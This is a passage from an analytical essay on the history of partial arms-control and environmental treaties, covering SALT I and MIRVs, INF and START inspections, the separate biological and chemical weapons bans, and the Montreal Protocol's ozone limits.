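The Soviet government feared espionage and refused inspections, so the parties relied entirely on national technical means (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). These worked for silos, which are large and stay in one place. But American negotiators wanted to ban missiles on trucks because they would be hard to verify, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021). The negotiators ended up issuing a formal statement that deploying such missiles would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

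The United States gave up very little by accepting the ceilings. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser at the time, later wrote in *A New Approach to Arms Control*, published in Time, that they matched the forces the Pentagon had chosen long before anyone thought of arms control.

### One launcher, several warheads

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, releases several warheads in flight and aims each at a different target. A country can therefore multiply its warheads without building new launchers.

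The American land-based force shows how this worked. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US*, a set of force tables, record that by July 1975 it included 550 Minuteman III missiles, each with up to three warheads. The other 450 Minuteman IIs and 54 Titan IIs carried one each. The launchers come to 550 + 450 + 54 = 1,054, exactly the SALT I ceiling. The warheads come to (550 × 3) + 450 + 54 = 2,154, about twice as many as the same silos would have held with one warhead per missile. (Ten of the Minuteman IIs actually carried radio transmitters for sending launch orders in a war, so the real maximum was 2,144.)

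The Soviet Union did the same with bigger missiles. Its three new types carried four, six and eight warheads, and a later version of the largest carried ten. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) reconstructs the build-up from Soviet archives. By 1978–79, almost 500 of the new missiles carried more than 3,000 warheads, while the number of modern land-based launchers stayed close to 1,400 from 1976 to 1990.

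According to Pentagon figures collected by the Natural Resources Defense Council, the United States had 5,700 warheads across all its long-range forces in mid-1972 and the Soviet Union had 2,500. By January 1981 they had 9,000 and 7,000. Norris and Cochran think the Pentagon's public figures were too low for both countries. They estimate that the Soviet total rose from 2,550 at the end of 1972 to 11,540 at the end of 1989. MIRVs accounted for only part of the growth. The United States, for example, put 1,600 cruise missiles on its bombers, which the Interim Agreement did not cover.

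### Whether the freeze caused the build-up

The build-up began before the freeze, although the episode looks like a textbook case of displacement and one history of it is titled *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*. *The Origin of MIRV* reports that American engineers were working on MIRVs in the early 1960s. The first Minuteman IIIs went on alert in August 1970, and the first submarine with multiple-warhead Poseidon missiles left on patrol in March 1971.

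The Soviet programmes also began before SALT I. Podvig dates the start of development to 1969 for the largest of the three missiles and 1970 for the other two, although deployment began only in 1974. The decision to build them followed an argument within the Soviet leadership about whether to keep relying on vulnerable missiles. The winning side wanted a force that could survive an attack and strike back, which meant stronger silos and more warheads per missile. A limit on launchers may have strengthened their case, but they also had these reasons, which did not depend on the limit.

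Officials in Washington knew the agreement would not restrict these plans and considered that a selling point. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from Kissinger's office, assured readers that the agreement "does not affect the things we are doing (MIRV)".

Kissinger told Congress that June that SALT might indirectly slow the growth in warheads. "Perhaps the premium on MIRVs will be reduced", he said in testimony quoted by the Stimson Center. This was a reasonable hope, because the Americans had first developed MIRVs to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and a companion treaty signed at the same summit strictly limited those defences. If defences had been the main reason for MIRVs, the build-up should have slowed. Both countries kept adding warheads, so they must have had other motives by then.

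Without an agreement, the Soviet Union could have dug more silos and filled those with multiple-warhead missiles too, so the freeze probably did no harm and may have kept the totals down somewhat. But it was much worse than a ban on MIRVs would have been, which some State Department officials wanted. According to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, the White House and the Pentagon opposed a ban because Nixon and Kissinger hoped MIRVs would restore American superiority. They underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would catch up.

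A ban on testing multiple warheads might have been verifiable if both sides had accepted it before either had a working system. Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried, but new missiles need flight tests, which radar can follow from a distance. By May 1972 the Americans had been deploying their system for almost two years. The limits of verification were a real obstacle to a ban, but they also gave an excuse to people who wanted the weapons anyway. Similarly, the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests was far looser than seismology required.

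Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. The arms-control analyst Michael Krepon, writing in Arms Control Wonk (2016), doesn't believe him and argues that Kissinger and every other key participant knew warhead numbers would rise sharply.

### How free warheads damaged the next treaty

The warheads also made a fuller agreement harder to reach. In the late 1970s American critics warned of a "window of vulnerability", a period when the Soviet Union could destroy nearly all American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Podvig quotes a typical claim that the Soviet Union could destroy about 90 percent of these missiles by firing only 210 of its own 1,400.

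The figure of 210 depends on MIRVs. With ten warheads each, 210 missiles deliver 2,100 warheads, or about two for each of the 1,054 American silos. If each missile had carried only one warhead, the same attack would have taken about 2,100 missiles, more than the Soviet Union had on land, and the attacker would have used two missiles for every one it destroyed. The two governments had limited launchers but not warheads, which allowed a shift to MIRVs that made striking first look more attractive.

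The fear was exaggerated. American intelligence estimated that the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s would land within about 220–280 metres of their targets half the time. Soviet test records show 350–400 metres, a large difference when the target is a hardened silo. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force of 1991 barely had the capability that American analysts had attributed to it a decade earlier. Still, critics cited the threat when arguing against SALT II, and it helped to justify new American weapons, including the MX and Trident II missiles.

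SALT II put some limits on MIRVs. Negotiators had agreed in outline in 1974 to allow each side 1,320 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, more than enough for the build-up to continue. The Senate never approved the treaty that followed in 1979. Even so, Norris and Cochran note that in 1985 the Reagan administration retired a missile submarine to stay within the treaty's MIRV ceiling. The step-by-step approach therefore produced some restraint, but only after both sides had deployed thousands of the extra warheads.

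### Inspectors at the factory gate

President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including those with conventional warheads, but did not limit long-range arsenals. Over the next three years the United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846.

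A total ban is easier to verify than a ceiling, because a single banned missile is a violation and nobody has to agree on a count. The inspections were nonetheless far more intrusive than anything the two countries had accepted before. Harahan (1993), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, describes five kinds:

- baseline inspections, to check each side's initial list of missiles and equipment;
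- elimination inspections, to watch the missiles being destroyed;
- close-out inspections, to confirm that a site had stopped all banned activity;
- short-notice inspections of listed sites;
- continuous monitoring at the gates of one missile plant in each country.

The last of these dealt with a problem at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city. A plant there had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters on similar railway cars, so a banned missile might leave the plant disguised as a legal one.

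Harahan's chapter *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes the solution. Up to 30 American inspectors could live at Votkinsk and watch the gates around the clock for up to 13 years. They could not enter the plant, but they could patrol its perimeter and weigh, measure and scan any railway car large enough to hold an SS-20. The scanner showed the length and diameter of the missile inside. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07, so a difference of 20 centimetres could distinguish a violation from a legal shipment. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also choose a canister and have it opened. Soviet inspectors got similar rights at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

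Inspectors went only to sites the other side had declared, so satellites and intelligence agencies still had to find any secret ones. The inspections also did nothing to slow production of the SS-25, which the INF Treaty allowed. Podvig's table shows 149 in service in 1987 and 288 in 1990, though the Soviet Union had been developing the missile since 1977 and would probably have built it even without the treaty.

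### An agency looking for its next treaty

When Reagan signed the treaty, no part of the American government could carry out these inspections, so his administration set up the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988. *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (Willford, 1997) reports that the agency began that February with 40 people, many of them Russian linguists or former military attachés, and practised on American bases before its first real inspection in July.

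In May 1990, President George H. W. Bush told the agency to prepare for four more agreements then under negotiation or revision, covering long-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe, chemical weapons and underground nuclear tests. According to Harahan's *Epilogue*, he cited the agency's experience, the time it took to find and train linguists, and the number of treaties on the way. The agency grew to 241 people by the end of 1990, 517 a year later and more than 840 by the end of 1996. Much of the increase was for the conventional forces treaty, which had six official languages and over a thousand sites to inspect.

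START, which Bush and Gorbachev signed on 31 July 1991, kept much of the INF Treaty's approach to verification. It required each side to share data about its missiles and let the other check the data on site. It kept baseline, elimination and close-out inspections and added new kinds, for a total of 12 according to the PIR Center (2020), a Russian research institute. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* lists inspections of suspect sites and of mobile missiles after they had dispersed from their bases. Inspectors also continuously monitored the production of mobile missiles. The Americans at Votkinsk stayed on because START covered the plant too, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

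Negotiators in 1972 had no good way to count missiles on trucks. By 1991 they had tested one on a class of weapons that mattered less to both sides than their long-range forces. SALT I had provided no comparable test. It relied on satellites that both countries already had, and after seven more years of talks, SALT II also relied on national technical means.

START also limited warheads, which SALT I had not. Richard Burt, the chief American negotiator, complained in December 1989 that the SALT agreements had "actually permitted both sides to build up their arms", as quoted in The Washington Post's *START Treaty Will impose First Numerical Limits on Warheads* (1990). Burt was promoting his own treaty, but the figures support his claim. Norris and Cochran's count of Soviet and Russian long-range warheads peaked in 1989 and had fallen to about 7,250 by 1996.

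### How much was Gorbachev

Perhaps the INF Treaty and START both came from a change of policy in Moscow, and the first did not lead to the second. Soviet leaders before Gorbachev had refused most inspections for decades, but Gorbachev let American seismologists work near the main Soviet test site more than a year before he signed the INF Treaty. Since he was already willing to admit foreigners to secret places, he might have accepted inspections of long-range missiles without trying them on shorter-range ones first.

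This explains why the Soviet Union agreed to inspectors, and partial agreements contributed little to that decision. Fifteen years of SALT had not changed the Soviet position. Baker correctly observes that all the strongest systems for verifying nuclear agreements followed weaker ones, but a weak system can also stay weak for a long time if one government wants it to.

The INF Treaty helps to explain what happened next. Besides willingness, START required trained linguists, a scanner that could measure a missile inside a railway car, and rules about who could open a canister. Without the INF Treaty, negotiators would have had to arrange all of this during START, for weapons that both sides guarded more closely. They had little time to spare, since Gorbachev was in power for only a few months after they finished. Harahan and Willford both wrote for the inspection agency and had reason to stress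 its importance, but Bush's decision in 1990 to build on the agency's experience is good evidence that this experience saved time.

The inspections also outlasted Gorbachev, continuing without interruption through the attempted coup of August 1991 and the collapse of the Soviet Union that December. But President Yeltsin also wanted good relations with Washington, so the change of leader did not severely test whether inspections could survive hostility.

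### The end of New START

The INF Treaty's inspections did not prevent its later collapse. The United States accused Russia of violating the treaty from at least 2013 and withdrew in 2019, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*. Two former directors of the inspection agency wrote in Defense One (2020) that the inspections had not failed, since they had lapsed after both sides destroyed their missiles. This is fair to the inspectors, but it also means the treaty had no inspections during the dispute over Russia's compliance.

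New START, signed in 2010, used a cheaper version of START's verification system. According to Baker, it merged the many kinds of inspection into two and dropped the permanent teams at factory gates, reportedly because they were expensive and not very useful. START had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on individual missiles, which satellites could not do in 1972.

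Those visits ran into trouble well before the treaty ended. In *New New START or New Finish?* (November 2022), Lewis and Stein were already asking how the two countries could resume talks under Covid restrictions or hold inspections during the war in Ukraine.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a limit on their long-range nuclear forces for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. President Putin had offered to keep to the old limits for a year if the United States did the same. Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026; roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"). The Russian newspaper reported that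 there was still no dialogue six months after the treaty expired.

A Kremlin spokesman said in late September that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to a Russian state outlet (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). The Trump administration may yet get its broader agreement, but so far it has given up a partial one without starting negotiations on a replacement.

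Little remains of the inspections. The 1990 protocols on underground tests still apply, but neither country has held a test to monitor since 1992. For missiles, both again rely on satellites and other national technical means. In July 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, said Washington had confirmed that it was ready to use its "return potential", the stored warheads that could be put back on existing missiles (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*, Russian state television). Gatilov was blaming the United States for the treaty's end, but either country could now add warheads this way, and satellite images would show the same number of silos as before.

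## Banning biological weapons before chemical weapons

The 1963 test ban and SALT I covered only what the parties could monitor. By contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned weapons for which governments had given up on verification. Those governments said they wanted to ban chemical weapons too, but they put that off until they could agree on inspections, and the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature only in January 1993.

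Before 1972 the main restraint on both kinds of weapon was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits using them in war but not making or storing them. Many governments had joined it while reserving the right to retaliate in kind, and the United States had not ratified it.

### Why Britain proposed a separate treaty

In August 1968 British diplomats in Geneva proposed a new treaty on biological weapons alone. They conceded in their working paper, reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969), that verification in the usual sense was "not possible" for either kind of weapon. Doctors and vets needed the same germs that a weapons programme would use, and anyone could grow them quickly and cheaply in a makeshift laboratory.

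Governments would risk less by trusting each other on biological weapons than on chemical ones. Armies had used gas on a large scale in the First World War, and some governments thought they might need it again, so they were unlikely to give up their stocks without adequate verification. Germs were not an established weapon of war, and most people found them even more abhorrent than gas. The British wrote that the choice for biological weapons was between a new treaty without strict verification and doing nothing.

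Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the American arms-control agency, explained to the senators how chemical and biological weapons differ militarily. A shell holding six pounds of the nerve gas sarin could, within seconds, kill most people without masks in an area about the size of two football fields. Germs take one to a few days to make anyone ill, so they are of little use in the middle of a battle. Military planners had considered them mainly for attacks on large areas.

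The British government told Parliament in July 1969 that its draft treaty was a step towards eliminating both biological and chemical weapons, according to Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare*. To check compliance, its 1968 paper had suggested that experts under the United Nations could investigate accusations and that governments should open suspicious research to international investigation.

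President Nixon made the British plan much more likely to succeed. In November 1969 he renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of American stocks and backed a treaty. In *The Control of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1972) writes that the Army believed it could still develop toxins because these poisons, though made by living things, are technically chemicals. But making toxins at the time meant growing bacteria, and nobody would have trusted a ban on germ weapons while that work continued in secret. Nixon renounced toxins too in February 1970.

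### The objections

The Soviet Union and its allies wanted a single treaty banning both biological and chemical weapons, with almost no verification. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Four Hundred and Ninety-First Meeting* (1970) covers the debate that August. Soviet diplomats had claimed that a separate biological ban would encourage governments to build up chemical arsenals. The Polish delegate, Włodzimierz Natorf, said it would in effect legalise some chemical warfare, much as Kuznetsov had said in 1962 that a partial test ban would legalise underground tests. Natorf also suspected that Washington wanted to keep using chemicals in Vietnam, where American forces were spraying tear gas and herbicides.

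James Leonard, speaking for the United States, disputed the prediction that banning biological weapons would lead states to make more chemical ones. He argued that gas was a battlefield weapon that could deter an enemy from using gas, whereas germs acted too slowly to be much good for retaliation, so an army that gave up germs would have no reason to make more gas. He added that the United States had produced no lethal chemical weapons since Nixon's announcement. It did not resume production until 1987, which is fairly good evidence that he was right, at least about his own country.

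Leonard was less consistent about verification. He rejected the Soviet draft partly because it relied on complaints to the United Nations Security Council. He said a government might not know it had grounds for complaint until it was too late. Yet the biological treaty eventually relied on the same procedure. Any permanent member of the Council can veto action on a complaint, including one against itself. Lederberg notes that an earlier British draft would have avoided the veto by sending complaints to the UN Secretary-General for investigation.

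A group of 12 mostly non-aligned states had a better objection than the Soviet one. They argued in a memorandum that month that governments should keep dealing with the two kinds of weapon together. Lederberg describes the fear behind such objections, which was that once biological weapons were banned, failure to ban chemical weapons would matter less and so become more likely.

Mexico, one of the 12, suggested that governments renounce biological weapons unilaterally while they negotiated a ban on both biological and chemical weapons, so that biological programmes could stop without a separate treaty. Nixon had already renounced biological weapons, and Alva Myrdal of Sweden had told the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament that his renunciation did not depend on reciprocity or verification. Canada had gone further and renounced chemical weapons too, except for riot-control agents.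 But unilateral promises would have bound only the governments that made them, and would have been easier to abandon than a treaty.

### Article IX

On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union and six allies abruptly submitted a draft treaty on biological weapons and toxins alone. Lederberg could only guess why. He suggested that Soviet leaders may have wanted to keep their chemical weapons, or feared being blamed for blocking even a limited treaty, but he thought it more likely that they wanted better relations with the West as the United States and China drew closer.

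With both superpowers now in favour of separation, its opponents tried to tie the biological treaty to a later chemical one. The United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1971) describes how 11 delegations, including Mexico, Sweden and India, pressed for a stronger commitment to further negotiations. That commitment became Article IX of the convention, in which the parties affirm the "recognized objective of effective prohibition of chemical weapons" and undertake to continue negotiating in good faith towards an early agreement. The preamble calls the biological ban "a first possible step". Article XII provides for a review conference after five years, which was also to examine progress on chemical weapons.

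This promise to keep negotiating was stronger than the one in the preamble to the 1963 treaty, because Article IX is a binding part of the convention and the parties knew when they would next have to account for it. But the article set no deadline, so a government could negotiate for decades without agreeing to anything and still claim to be complying.

Mexico proposed an extra article to make the delay less useful to governments still developing chemical weapons. Under it, the parties would stop developing, producing and stockpiling the most lethal chemical agents until a chemical treaty was ready. The convention's sponsors did not include it. According to the United Nations' *Question of Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1971), a committee of the General Assembly endorsed a similar appeal that December in a non-binding resolution, by 96 votes to none. The Soviet Union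 voted for it, and the United States and Britain were among 11 states that abstained.

### Twenty-one years to a chemical ban

A British minister assured Parliament in November 1971 that talks on chemical weapons would resume in the new year (Hansard 1971). They did, and Japan submitted a draft treaty in April 1974. But chemical weapons were changing during the talks, and SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, reported fears that governments would destroy old weapons only to replace them with new ones. One new design, the binary weapon, carries two less dangerous chemicals that combine into nerve gas after firing.

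The Committee on Disarmament's *Verification and Control Requirements for a Chemical Arms Control Treaty* (1981) described nearly 15 years of negotiation without success. That period began several years before the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, so negotiators had also failed to ban chemical weapons when they were still discussing them together with biological weapons.

Pugwash (1982), an international organisation of scientists concerned with arms control, attributed the latest standstill in the chemical weapons talks largely to American accusations that the Soviet Union was complicit in chemical attacks in Afghanistan, Cambodia and Laos. Moscow denied the accusations and called them an excuse for American rearmament. Most participants at the Pugwash meeting thought the published evidence was far too weak to support them. Washington had also decided to produce binary chemical weapons.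 A treaty covering both biological and chemical weapons would have run into the same disputes.

Verification remained the largest obstacle until Soviet policy changed. In 1987, the year of the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union also accepted the principle of compulsory short-notice inspections for chemical weapons. Iraq's gas attacks on Iranian troops, and on the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, gave governments another reason to act. Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, and it entered into force in 1997.

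The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to declare and destroy its chemical weapons. Each party must also declare factories that make or use certain chemicals, and inspectors from a permanent organisation in The Hague check the declarations. Any party can request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another, and the accused government cannot simply refuse. By 2023 the parties had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, but inspectors gathered evidence against it.

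Separating the two bans probably did little to delay the chemical weapons treaty. A joint ban would have needed the same chemical inspections, which the Soviet Union would not accept until the late 1980s. The popular biological ban was also weak leverage for a chemical one, though opponents of separation had hoped to use it that way. The United States had already given up biological weapons without asking for anything in return, and later Soviet conduct showed that Soviet leaders did not value a biological ban enough to obey it.

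The complacency argument is a little stronger for the United States. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died near an Army nerve-gas testing ground in Utah, and a television programme the following February spread public alarm about chemical and biological weapons. Nixon's announcement and the 1972 convention may have calmed some of that alarm. But much of it was about accidents at home and the war in Vietnam, and even a lasting American campaign would have struggled to persuade Moscow to admit inspectors.

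Article IX helped keep chemical weapons on the agenda through years when neither superpower was in a hurry to ban them. It gave governments such as Mexico's a legal commitment to cite, and made it awkward for Washington or Moscow to abandon the talks. According to BWPP (2022), a network of groups that monitors the biological convention, the parties could by 2022 consider the chemical treaty called for in Article IX accomplished. But it is hard to find a concession that any government made because of the article. The talks had begun before it existed and succeeded after a change in Soviet policy that had much wider causes.

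### Cheating on the biological ban

Western governments accepted an unverified biological ban because they thought a cheater would gain little. Lederberg adds that they preferred the risk of secret violations to a race in biological weapons, which would have spread the technology to many more countries. Their choice shows that how much verification a government demands depends on what it fears losing as well as on what its instruments can detect. In 1963 the United States would not accept a nuclear test ban under which a few underground tests could go undetected, but less than a decade later it accepted a treaty under which another country could hide an entire biological weapons programme.

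The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it. In 1972, Lederberg had noticed that the Soviet government released nothing comparable to the American reports of destroyed stocks and converted laboratories. Within a few years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that developed biological weapons. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

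In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The convention required parties to consult one another about such problems but gave American scientists no right to visit the site. President Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme only in 1992, and Meselson then led a team that traced the infections to a plume of spores from the laboratory.

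The biological convention had almost the opposite outcome to the 1963 treaty. Under that treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, where others could easily detect the tests, and continued legally underground. The biological convention left Soviet scientists no legal form of the weapon to work on, but they could continue the banned work in secret. The ban may still have discouraged other governments from following the superpowers. Nobody can say how many, since a government that never starts a programme leaves little evidence of why.

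### The failed verification protocol

The chemical convention gave diplomats hope that they could repair the biological one. They intended to use the chemical convention's verification system as a blueprint, according to The Trench's *Reflections of a negotiator on the BTWC Ad Hoc Group*. Government experts began studying possible measures after a review conference in 1991. In January 1995 negotiators started work on a protocol, an additional treaty that would set up an inspection system, and some hoped to finish by late 1996.

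Negotiators had a nearly complete text in the summer of 2001 when the United States withdrew its support. The talks stopped that August. In October, Argentina and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations expressed regret at the failure, according to the Acronym Institute's *General Debate of the UN First Committee* (2001). The next review conference opened in November amid what Rissanen's *Calm After the Storm* (2001) calls "turmoil" over a blunt American statement.

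Biological weapons were harder to inspect for than chemical weapons. Daley points out that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and that the building that houses it may contain trade secrets. But he also blames politics, including disputes over commercial secrecy, biodefence research and export controls.

Separating the two treaties may have made those disputes harder to settle. In the chemical negotiations, a government that wanted its rivals to disarm had to accept inspectors too. By 2001 the biological ban had been in force for 26 years, so a government could reject the protocol and keep the ban. Separation may have done more to remove the pressure for biological verification than to remove the pressure for a chemical treaty, which was what critics had worried about in 1970.

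Keeping the two together would also have carried risks. Biological weapons might have remained legal until 1993, and arguments about fermenters might have delayed the chemical ban or weakened its inspections. To avoid both problems, the negotiators of 1971 could have included a duty to negotiate biological verification in the convention. Article IX requires negotiations only on chemical weapons.

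Another attempt to revive the protocol failed in 2011. In 2022 the parties set up a working group that could again consider verification and legally binding measures, though Dando and Whitby (2024) thought rapid progress unlikely.

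## The Montreal Protocol on ozone

In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed that by the end of the 1990s they would halve their production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were damaging the ozone layer. In November 1992 they agreed that richer countries would almost completely stop producing and consuming CFCs by 1996. No partial agreement on weapons expanded as quickly as the Montreal Protocol. The nuclear powers, for example, took 33 years to get from a partial test ban to a comprehensive one.

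CFCs are stable, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams, solvents and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could break down ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

In the late 1970s the United States, Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries banned CFC spray cans, but this first step did not lead to broader controls. The bans cost almost nothing because pump sprays and roll-ons could do the same job, according to *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023). In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed freezing the other uses of CFCs, but industry blocked the proposal. Public concern also faded, largely because the science was uncertain and the new Reagan administration opposed regulation. The bans may also have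 made people complacent, since spray cans were the use of CFCs they saw most often.

### What the 1987 treaty covered

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) limits five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds used to put out fires. Richer countries had to freeze CFCs at their 1986 level from July 1989, then cut them by 20 percent from July 1993 and by 50 percent from July 1998. They had to freeze halons from 1992. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could wait ten years longer.

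The negotiators designed the limits so that countries could not evade them by switching between CFCs. Each country multiplies its tonnage of each chemical by a score for how much that chemical damages ozone, and the limit applies to the total. The score is 1.0 for CFC-12 and 0.8 for CFC-113, so a country can replace four tonnes of CFC-12 with five tonnes of CFC-113, which do the same damage.

Cost and gaps in the science, not verification, kept the treaty partial. Governments could have counted production of other ozone-destroying chemicals, such as the solvents carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, in much the same way. A 1987 draft in the files of the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, suggested leaving halons until after a scientific review in 1990, because negotiators wanted more data on their use and effects. Dugoua thinks the 50 percent cut in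 CFCs reflected what industry believed it could achieve in a reasonable time.

The 1987 limits were too weak to protect the ozone layer. *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?*, a guide from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, shows that they would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere. The first revision, in 1990, would not have reversed the build-up either. Projections first showed a long-term decline under the 1992 terms.

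### From a half to zero

The parties replaced the original timetable twice in five years. The limits below, for richer countries, come from the treaty and from the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London* (1990) and *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen* (1992).

| Agreed at | CFCs, as a percentage of 1986 | Halons, as a percentage of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100 from July 1989; 80 from July 1993; 50 from July 1998 | 100 from 1992 |
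| London, 1990 | 50 from 1995; 15 from 1997; 0 from 2000 | 100 from 1992; 50 from 1995; 0 from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 25 from 1994; 0 from 1996 | 0 from 1994 |

A limit of zero still allowed some production. The parties could exempt uses they agreed were essential, and factories in richer countries could produce up to 15 percent of their 1986 output for developing countries.

The parties also extended the treaty to more chemicals. In London they added the remaining CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, and in Copenhagen they added three more groups, including the pesticide methyl bromide. The current text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, has separate controls for ten groups of chemicals, compared with two in 1987.

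Bad news about the ozone layer helped drive these revisions. Scientists had reported severe depletion over Antarctica in 1985, and in March 1988, six months after the Montreal meeting, they attributed it to CFCs. The 1963 test ban quickly ended most of the fallout that had alarmed people, but CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the ozone hole persisted after the first agreement. A treaty that ended the damage sooner might have produced more complacency.

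### Reviews and votes

The 1987 negotiators expected to revise the limits and scheduled regular reviews, which the 1963 test ban did not have. The parties had to reassess the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using reports from panels of scientific, environmental, technical and economic experts. The panels still follow this timetable, and the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) expected their next scientific assessment at the end of the year.

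After an assessment, the parties could tighten the limits on any chemical already in the treaty. They had to seek consensus first, but if that failed, two thirds of those voting could decide, provided they represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The decision bound every party, including those that had voted against it, six months after official notification, without ratification by national legislatures. Under the 1963 treaty, by contrast, any of the three original parties could veto an amendment.

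Adding a new chemical took longer because it required an amendment, which each country had to ratify. The parties used both procedures at the London meeting of June 1990. The faster CFC timetable came into force about eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991). The controls on new chemicals took more than two years, coming into force on 10 August 1992, according to its *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), and then only for countries that had ratified them.

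The protocol's limits would also have tightened without any further agreement. The 50 percent cut was due to take effect in 1998 unless two thirds of the parties, accounting for two thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. Under the 1974 treaty on underground nuclear tests, by contrast, the limit would stay at 150 kilotons unless both governments agreed to change it.

### Trade bans and a fund

Unlike the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, the Montreal Protocol could take effect without every important country. It needed only 11 ratifications, from countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986, and it came into force on 1 January 1989.

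Starting early created a risk that companies might move CFC production to countries outside the treaty. The parties therefore agreed to stop buying CFCs and halons from non-parties within a year. They would then list products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those too. They also agreed to consider restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them. This could have affected electronics, because factories cleaned microchips with CFCs.

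In London the parties extended the trade rules. They banned exports to non-parties from 1993 and decided to treat any country that had not accepted the controls on a chemical as a non-party for trade in that chemical. This gave countries that had ratified the original protocol a commercial reason to ratify the amendments. Dugoua credits the trade measures with making the treaty binding in practice and cites research arguing that they brought in almost every country. By 2009 every country had ratified the original protocol.

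Trade bans alone would have been a harsh way to recruit poorer countries, which had done little to cause the damage. The 1987 text offered them a delay and a vague promise to help arrange aid. China and India did not sign it. The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment* (1990) contains a much firmer promise that richer countries would pay "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance through a new Multilateral Fund. The amendment also states that poorer countries' ability to comply would depend on this money and on access to technology. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

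The fund still operates, and in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

### Checking the figures

The parties check one another's compliance mainly through annual reports, in which each country states how much of each chemical it produced, imported and exported. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so nobody has to count refrigerators or spray cans. One country's exports should also appear as another's imports, which makes some false reports easier to spot. The treaty gives no party the right to send inspectors into a suspicious factory.

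Atmospheric measurements provide an independent check on total emissions. They have revealed unreported emissions of CFC-11, though NOAA considers these a small part of why ozone-destroying chemicals have declined more slowly than it projected in 2007. Emissions of another controlled chemical, HFC-23, also exceed what countries report. Global measurements can show that someone is producing too much, but identifying who requires stations near the source.

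At their November 2026 meeting, the parties could not agree on how to set up more monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, on stronger data reporting, or on measures against illegal trade. The limits on chemicals have grown much faster than the system for checking them. For most of the treaty's history this mattered little, because most countries had good reasons to comply.

### Why industry came to support wider limits

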